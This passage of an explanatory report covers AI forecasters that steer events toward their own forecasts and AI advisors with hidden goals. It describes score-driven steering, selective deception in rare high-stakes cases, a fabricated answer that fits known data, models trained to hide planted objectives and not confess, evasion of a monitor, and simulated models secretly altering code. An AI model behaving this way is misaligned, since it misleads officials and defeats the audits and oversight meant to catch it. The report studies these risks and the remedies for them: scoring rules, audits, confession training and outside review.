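Steering requires only that the forecaster is selected for accuracy and can, in effect, take its own influence into account, so it can happen even if the forecaster doesn't want the bank to fail. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways this could happen in an AI system. The system might compare possible forecasts by the score it expects from each. Developers or customers might keep the systems with the best live records, including some that did well by steering. A system trained only on past events might also keep pursuing a good score after people begin to act on its forecasts.

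A regulator could catch the forecaster in the table by checking its calibration, since runs would follow 10% of its 0% forecasts. But this check fails when several forecasts are self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. A forecaster could choose any of them and be honest and perfectly calibrated. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% would do equally well, and better than 60%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give.

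### Do current AI forecasters steer?

There seems to be no published evidence that today's language-model forecasters steer events to improve their scores, but nobody seems to have tested for it.

Developers do train language models to forecast accurately. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes rewarding a model with the Brier score, reversed so that more accurate forecasts score higher, and *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same reward for a more recent system. That system trains on questions that already have answers. A forecast can't change a settled event, so this training can't directly reward the model for steering events toward its forecasts.

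Training on live events removes that protection. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained forecasting agents on real outcomes as they arrived, for eight consecutive days. The risk there was probably small, because a forecast that nobody outside the laboratory reads cannot influence events. It would be larger if a developer kept training a system on the outcomes of forecasts that ministries were already using. A government that renews its contract with whichever supplier has the best live record creates a weaker version of the same pressure.

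The closest experimental evidence comes from simpler systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests in which a learning algorithm could do better by changing the data it would later receive. Some algorithms did so, including ones in which an outer training process adjusted how an inner one learned. A change to the training stopped this behaviour. The experiments show that it can emerge without anyone intending it, but they are weak evidence about language models because they used toy algorithms.

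Extreme forecasts alone would not prove steering. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that long training on outcomes can push a model's forecasts towards 0% or 100%, probably because the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. A better test would be to ask a model the same question twice, telling it once that its forecast will stay sealed and once that depositors will read it, and then check whether the forecast changes more than it should if the model were honestly accounting for their reaction. Researchers could also adapt the simulated market in *Machine Spirits* (2026), where six language models repeatedly forecast a price that their own forecasts determine.

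### Changing the score or the training

A government can reduce a forecast's influence by keeping it secret until after the event, much as the Federal Reserve does with its staff forecasts. But the officials who read it will still act on it, and nobody else can check the forecaster's record in the meantime. Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid forecasters instead predicted only a short time ahead, so that new policies would have little effect on the result. Such short-range forecasts also give officials little time to act.

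Oesterheld and colleagues instead looked for a scoring rule that works despite the influence. For an event with two outcomes, they found one. They assume an upper limit on how far the true chance moves for each point of change in the forecast, which is 0.8 for the bank in the table. The payment then grows exponentially with the forecast. One rule of this kind pays

e^(Kp) × (y − p + 1/K),

where y is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't, and higher is better. As K increases, the penalty for inaccuracy grows faster than the gain from steering. With K = 80, the forecaster does best by publishing 55%, and the true chance is then 54%.

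To achieve this accuracy, the same rule penalizes a small misstatement about 600,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has stakes that vary exponentially. They point out that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert this way, and that an AI system trained on such a score might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low.

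The rule also favours some self-consistent forecasts over others. For the bank that could settle at a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, the rule would give the highest reward to a forecast close to 90%. If the regulator applied the same formula to the bank's survival, the highest reward would go to a forecast close to a 10% chance of a run. So whoever chose the formula would also be choosing how likely a run was.

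With three or more outcomes, such as a bank surviving, collapsing or being sold to a rival, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy. Some error is unavoidable, and when the forecast's influence is small, the error grows at least in proportion to that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, using a score equivalent to Brier's. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

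Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability by scoring only the (p − q)² part. The honest forecast of 50% then scores 0, and forecasts of 0% or 100% score 0.01. But the regulator has to estimate q, which requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions. A transport ministry could collect these for traffic forecasts, but a bank regulator couldn't for the failure of a particular bank, which happens only once.

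Developers can also keep the score unchanged and train the system to ignore its influence. They observe what happened after the last forecast, train the system to predict those outcomes as if they were fixed, and repeat. If the first forecast for the bank in the table is 90%, the next two are 82% and 75.6%, and later forecasts approach 50%. For the bank with three self-consistent forecasts, the final forecast depends on the first. A system that starts at 59% ends at 10%, while one that starts at 61% ends at 90%.

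Scientist AI is a proposed design for a system that predicts but doesn't pursue goals. According to *AI Safety* (2026), its training would never reward a prediction for effects it had after deployment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds that when any of several forecasts would come true if issued, a separate part of the system should choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that any rule for choosing involves discretion, which a capable system could use to steer towards outcomes it favours.

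The objection is a good reason to show officials the whole list. If a bank will probably survive when the regulator publishes a 10% chance of failure and probably fail when the regulator publishes 90%, choosing between those forecasts is a policy decision that an accountable official should make. But if depositors learned that the regulator had picked the reassuring number, they might stop believing it, and the forecast would no longer be self-consistent.

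### Forecasting each possible response

In the Covid example, the forecaster could instead say that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever ministers do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes such forecasts when it projects temperatures for different levels of emissions.

Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it specifies. That assumption is reasonable for a virus, provided the public doesn't also change its behaviour on hearing the forecast, but less so for a bank. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 2% chance of a bank run if the government guarantees all deposits and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Depositors may read the second figure and withdraw their money before the government decides. The forecaster could make the forecast conditional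 on how many people withdraw, but the government would learn little from that about how to stop them.

Even when conditional forecasts describe cause and effect correctly, they also give forecasters a new way to cheat. Hudson uses an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, as do Boeken and colleagues, and it can be applied to a bank rescue. Suppose a merger would save the bank with a 50% chance and a loan would save it with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the regulator chooses the merger, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster gives the merger only a 20% chance, the regulator chooses the loan, and the expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody can test the false forecast, because the merger never happens.

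The regulator could prevent this by sometimes choosing an option at random and giving extra weight to the results of rarely chosen options. But it must be willing to choose the loan occasionally, even though it knows the loan is worse. Boeken and colleagues suggest paying the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out, with a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make misleading the regulator worthwhile. This requires the regulator to put a value on every outcome and know roughly how much better one option is than another, which it may have hired the forecaster to find out.

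### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and score each one by how much it beats the average of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the regulator towards a more predictable choice, its rivals' forecasts become easier too, and the advantage cancels out. Metaculus already compares bots and professionals with a head-to-head score of this form.

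In the rescue example, suppose one forecaster gives the merger a 20% chance while its rival honestly gives it 50%. The regulator follows the more favourable forecast for each option, so it chooses the merger, and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.09 on average. If both forecasters lied, either one could gain by telling the truth.

The idea also applies to the bank in the table. Suppose depositors respond to the average of two published forecasts. If both forecasters announce 0%, they tie. If one switches to 50%, the chance of a run rises to 30%, and the expected Brier scores are 0.25 for the forecaster who switched and 0.30 for the other. Announcing 50% is each forecaster's best choice whatever the other announces.

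Hudson proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can make the forecasters honest about the best option while the regulator always chooses it. This kind of honesty is therefore unlikely to emerge by accident. In a simulation with eight possible actions, ordinary training made models more accurate about the action that the simulated decision maker chose, but less accurate about the actions overall. The decision maker's results soon stopped improving under ordinary training but kept improving under zero-sum training, which also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. Hudson deliberately let ordinary training reward the models for their influence, so the experiment tests the remedy but isn't evidence that real systems manipulate people.

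The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. A forecaster that knows much more than its rival about loans would expect to win by more if the regulator chose a loan, so it might again have a reason to steer the choice. Hudson's simulation included models that disagreed, and they stayed honest, but he lists unequal information as an open problem. Governments would usually ask models from different companies, with different data. Asking two copies of one model would reduce that problem, but the copies would share mistakes, and the scoring would penalize neither for a mistake they both made.

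The options also have to be specific. If the regulator asks only about "a merger", a forecaster may still influence which merger the regulator arranges. Hudson shows that a regulator can search a long list of detailed options quickly by repeatedly dividing it in half, but the regulator still has to know which options to list.

### How human forecasters differ

Human forecasters have the same incentive, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on who makes the forecast. But a government can weaken that incentive by changing how it pays them. Chan shows that an expert on a fixed salary does best by being honest if audits impose a penalty that grows with the size of the misstatement. Chan doubts that this would work for an algorithm, because it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on one.

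Most human forecasters also have too few readers to affect events. A superforecaster who privately gives a bank a 50% chance of failing will not start a run. Schumer could alarm depositors because he was a senator. Even forecasters with a large audience may not know whether their forecasts make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that researchers still dispute whether an early lead helps the leading party or the one behind it.

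Central banks are the main exception. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has sometimes deliberately used its forecast's influence to signal where interest rates should go. But its members answer to Parliament, and they care more about low inflation than about their forecasting record.

An AI system could have a central bank's reach without a central bank's accountability. If depositors, bank treasurers and regulators all consulted the same system about the same bank, the system's answer could affect all of them on the same day, and its developers might not know how many people had acted on it. A government could estimate how much routine forecasts change outcomes by publishing a random selection of them, holding back the rest until after the event, and comparing the outcomes, but it could hardly do this with forecasts of bank runs.

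## Advisors with hidden goals

The slant that So and Imas found probably came from the models' instructions, and a forecaster that steers events may do so only to improve its score. An AI advisor could also mislead officials because it has a hidden goal, one it pursues without telling the people who use it. Training might produce such a goal by accident, or someone with access to the system might plant one. If the advisor gives good advice whenever the goal is not at stake, its track record will look like an honest advisor's.

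### What 10,000 good forecasts can prove

Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change a suspicion. The new odds that the suspicion is true are the old odds multiplied by the chance of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the suspicion is false.

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 1% chance that its AI advisor misleads people, but only in rare, high-stakes cases. The advisor then makes 10,000 good routine forecasts. An honest system of the same ability would have been just as likely to produce that record, so the chance that the advisor is deceptive is still 1%.

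The answer changes if a deceptive advisor sometimes gives itself away on routine questions:

| Chance that a deceptive advisor gives itself away on one routine question | Chance that the advisor is deceptive, after 10,000 clean forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.91% |
| None | 1% |

So a long record is excellent evidence that an advisor isn't careless or habitually dishonest, but almost no evidence about whether it behaves differently when the stakes are high. The ministry would learn much more from a few high-stakes cases. If a deceptive advisor misleads in half of them, honest advice in five would cut the probability that this advisor is deceptive from 1% to about 0.03%.

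Weather services regularly make high-stakes forecasts, such as those for hurricanes, that anyone can score within days. But a ministry that asks whether to rescue a bank may never learn what would have happened otherwise. An advisor that misleads selectively would be least likely to be caught on questions like that.

### A lie that fits the known data

An official can check a dishonest advisor's claims against established facts and still fail to catch it. *Friend or Foe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2025), gives a medical example.

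A hospital knows from past data that 40 of its 100 patients need a risky treatment, but not which 40. It counts each patient rightly treated as a gain of 1 and each patient wrongly treated as a loss of 1, so it treats a group only if at least half of the group needs it. With no further information, it treats nobody. Then it finds a marker that 40 patients have and 60 lack, and asks an AI how the marker relates to the need for treatment. In fact the marker picks out exactly the 40 who need it. The AI falsely reports that none of those 40 need treatment and that two-thirds of the other 60 do:

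| | 40 patients with the marker | 60 patients without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need treatment | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Need treatment, according to the AI | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Receive treatment | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The AI's total matches the hospital's data, so the hospital sees nothing wrong. The hospital treats 60 people who don't need treatment and nobody who does, for a result of −60. An honest answer would have produced +40.

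Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the AI's answer can affect. Suppose the hospital asks about a marker that only 19 patients have. A dishonest AI can get those 19 treated, but not the other 81. It would have to claim that at least 41 of the 81 need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 40 patients do. With a marker that 25 patients have, the AI could put all 40 among the other 75, which is more than half of them, and the hospital would treat all 75. Applying their method to three markers gives:

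| Patients with the marker | Best result with an honest AI | Worst result with a dishonest AI |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | +19 | −19 |
| 25 | +25 | −45 |
| 40 | +40 | −60 |

The right limit depends on how likely the AI is to be dishonest. Under Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, the best choice in this example is the 40-patient marker if that chance is below one-third, a marker that just under 20 patients have if it is between one-third and one-half, and no AI if it is above one-half. At the ministry's 1%, the hospital should use the AI fully, because the expected result is 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 60, or +39.

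If an advisor has a 1% chance of deceiving a government because of hidden goals and a 99% chance of helping honestly, its advice is still worth using unless the deception would do more than 99 times as much harm as the help would do good. Harm that large seems unlikely when a tax office chooses which returns to inspect, but quite possible when a government decides whether to go to war.

Unfortunately, this remedy works less well for single large decisions, where it is most needed, than for many small ones. A tax office can let an AI select 2% of the returns and choose the rest by its usual methods, so a dishonest AI could spoil only a small part of the work. A decision to go to war can't be divided this way. The government could still confine the AI to part of the question, such as estimating fuel supplies, but it would lose the AI's help with the rest.

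The hospital could also uncover the lie by watching what happens to its patients. If the AI's report were true, each of the 60 would have a two-thirds chance of benefiting, so the chance that none of the first five benefited would be (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. If the hospital treated five people, waited, and saw no benefit in any of them, it would have good reason to stop before wrongly treating the other 55. If it also treated a few patients with the marker, it would soon discover who needed the treatment.

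But this works only if results appear while most of the patients are still waiting, and if doctors can distinguish those results from natural recovery. If the benefit takes ten years to show, the hospital will have treated all 60 patients long before it sees any benefit. Governments often face both problems at once, as they did with the CBO's cost estimates, which could not be verified.

### Looking for the goal directly

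If outcomes come too late, officials could have someone examine the system itself for hidden or unintended behaviours. Researchers call this an alignment audit.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train such systems, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

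One model is a small sample, and it may have been easy to audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to audit, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. To plant the behaviours, they trained some models on example conversations that displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it, a method they adapted from Marks and colleagues. They then trained every model not to confess.

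The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time.

Some of the additional tools rely on the fact that a model may keep a secret when it answers as an assistant but reveal it when it does something else. The auditor can have the model continue a piece of plain text, or write the user's next message instead of its own reply. It can also write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model finish. None of this helped until a helper model supplied many varied prompts:

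| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

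The averages combine very different results for the two ways of planting a behaviour. With plain-text continuation, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The tool gave almost no advantage on models that had learned it from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. Tools that read a model's internal activity also helped mainly with document-trained models, and only with those that had received the weaker training against confession. Marks and colleagues' teams may therefore have done well partly because their model was of a type that is easier to audit.

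Real audits would be harder in some ways. Every model in the collection had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment did not measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model that had none. The auditor also found some behaviours easily because they appeared in ordinary answers. An advisor that slants its advice only during a rare crisis would give an auditor much less to notice. On the other hand, the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence its tools had found. A stronger auditor would probably do better, though stronger models may also be better at concealment.

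Even an imperfect audit is better evidence about hidden goals than thousands of routine forecasts. Suppose an audit catches 58% of hidden goals and never flags an honest system. If it finds nothing, the ministry's estimate of the chance of a hidden goal falls from 1% to about 0.4%. Repeating the audit may not lower the estimate much further, because a tool that misses a goal once will often miss it again.

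How much an audit can find also depends on the access the supplier gives. A ministry with an ordinary subscription can hold conversations with the model, which is roughly the 35.5% case. Having the model continue plain text requires lower-level access, and tools that look inside the model require access to the model itself. A government that wants a serious audit should write the access it needs into the contract.

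### Training a model to admit its objective

Auditors could learn more by asking a model about its goals if they had reason to expect an honest answer. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make honest answers more likely with a simple method.

The researchers took 385 school-level questions and wrote two short conversations about each, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, none of which mentioned a hidden objective.

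The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a secret purpose and told it to keep that purpose confidential. In one, the model had to organise travel for conference visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more. In another, it tutored a student while trying to obtain the student's email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

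Without the additional training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. After the training, it almost always admitted having one, and it made false admissions in no more than 1% of the cases where it had none. Its score on a scale that combines missed objectives and false admissions rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The model disclosed what the objective was less reliably. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. In three of the four tasks, this did not change when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story.

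The main weakness is that the researchers wrote each objective into the model's instructions, so the model had access to the wording. A goal acquired in training might influence a model's answers without the model being able to describe it. The method is therefore more promising for detecting secret instructions, such as a line an official added to favour a contractor, than goals that nobody wrote down.

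The training made the model more honest about its objective but no less likely to pursue it. GPT-4.1 completed the secret tasks about as often as before and still got past an automated monitor. An official would learn of the hidden objective only by asking, and the wording of the question would matter. Li and colleagues got the best results from direct questions about hidden objectives and the worst from questions about harm, partly because some of the objectives were not obviously harmful. An advisor that slanted its advice towards one country's trade policy might likewise deny that its advice was harmful.

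False admissions are a problem too if hidden goals are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 advisors have a hidden goal. Nearly all of the 100 would admit it, but at a false-admission rate of 1%, 99 of the 9,900 honest advisors would also say they had one. About half of the admissions would therefore be false. An admission would be a good reason to investigate an advisor but a poor reason to dismiss it.

### What outside reviewers can confirm

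Officials who can't audit a model themselves have to rely on its developer's account and on outsiders' assessments of it. Anthropic has published several such accounts. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) judged the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

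Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues at much greater length that the risk is low. The dangers it considers include a model undermining decisions within major governments. Its argument relies heavily on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately evade the company's checks. Anthropic has not caught its models in a serious secret scheme, which is good evidence that there isn't one if this claim is right, but very weak evidence if it is wrong. Anthropic lists this reliance among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that some misbehaviour appears only in particular contexts and is harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. The advisor that misleads only in rare, high-stakes cases would be an example.

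METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

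This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

This reasoning offers limited reassurance to a government that wants an advisor. It depends on the models' limited abilities, so it won't hold once models improve enough. It also applies less well to advice than to sabotage. To take over a company's computers, a model would have to complete many difficult steps without anyone noticing, whereas an advisor could mislead a minister by leaving one consideration out of a memo.

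METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on another part of Anthropic's case. It agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

Outside evaluators are getting better access. In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to internal models and their raw reasoning. But officials do not always get better information as a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found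 most informative, saying it could help competitors.

When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the removals, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The commercial reason may be a good one, but MPs who don't want to take Anthropic's word have to trust METR instead. METR provides some of the independent judgement that O'Neill asked for, but nobody else can challenge that judgement where it rests on evidence that only METR has seen.

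### How worried should a government be?

There seems to be no published case of a deployed AI advisor pursuing a hidden political aim. In the experiments on audits and confessions, researchers had trained the models to have hidden goals. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe models that misbehaved without such training, including some that secretly changed code and some that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, though only in simulations. These show that covert behaviour is possible, but are little help in estimating how often it would occur in a ministry. The 1% used above is only an illustration, and nobody has a good way to estimate the true figure.

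Human advisors also hide their motives. A civil servant may be trying to get a job in the industry they regulate, and a spy may give excellent advice for 20 years in order to be trusted at a critical moment. A human's track record protects against selective deception no better than an AI's. Governments still use human advisors, and they reduce the danger with background checks, declarations of financial interests and the threat of prison. Most of these precautions don't carry over to an AI system, because it has no bank account to inspect and courts have no obvious way to punish it.

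Auditors can, however, repeat a test on an AI as often as they like, and they could use repeated tests to look for secret loyalties as well as bias towards a boss. They could describe a trade dispute to the advisor, then describe it again with the two countries' names swapped. An advisor secretly loyal to one country would tend to favour it both times. An honest advisor's answers might also differ somewhat, because it knows things about the real countries, so the auditors would need to compare several models and use many disputes. Starting each comparison with a fresh copy of the advisor would prevent earlier comparisons from affecting later ones.

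They could also mix test questions with real ones. In a 2024 proposal mentioned by Fudenberg and Liang, Chen and colleagues show that this can work very well if the AI can't tell the tests from real requests and remembers little of earlier ones. With enough tests, a dishonest system either gets caught or has to behave well all the time. But models sometimes recognise tests, and Anthropic concedes that this may be more common than it believes.

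Copying also has a drawback. If 50 ministries use copies of one model, any hidden goal is the same in every office, whereas 50 disloyal officials would be unlikely to want the same thing. A minister who asks another department's AI for a second opinion may be consulting the same advisor.

Probably the strongest argument for AI advisors is that people can search the records of how they were trained. No government can review everything that shaped a human advisor's loyalties, but a developer has the data it used to train a model and can keep the earlier versions. The teams that succeeded in Marks and colleagues' study had access to their model's training data. These records help a ministry only if the supplier lets someone examine them.
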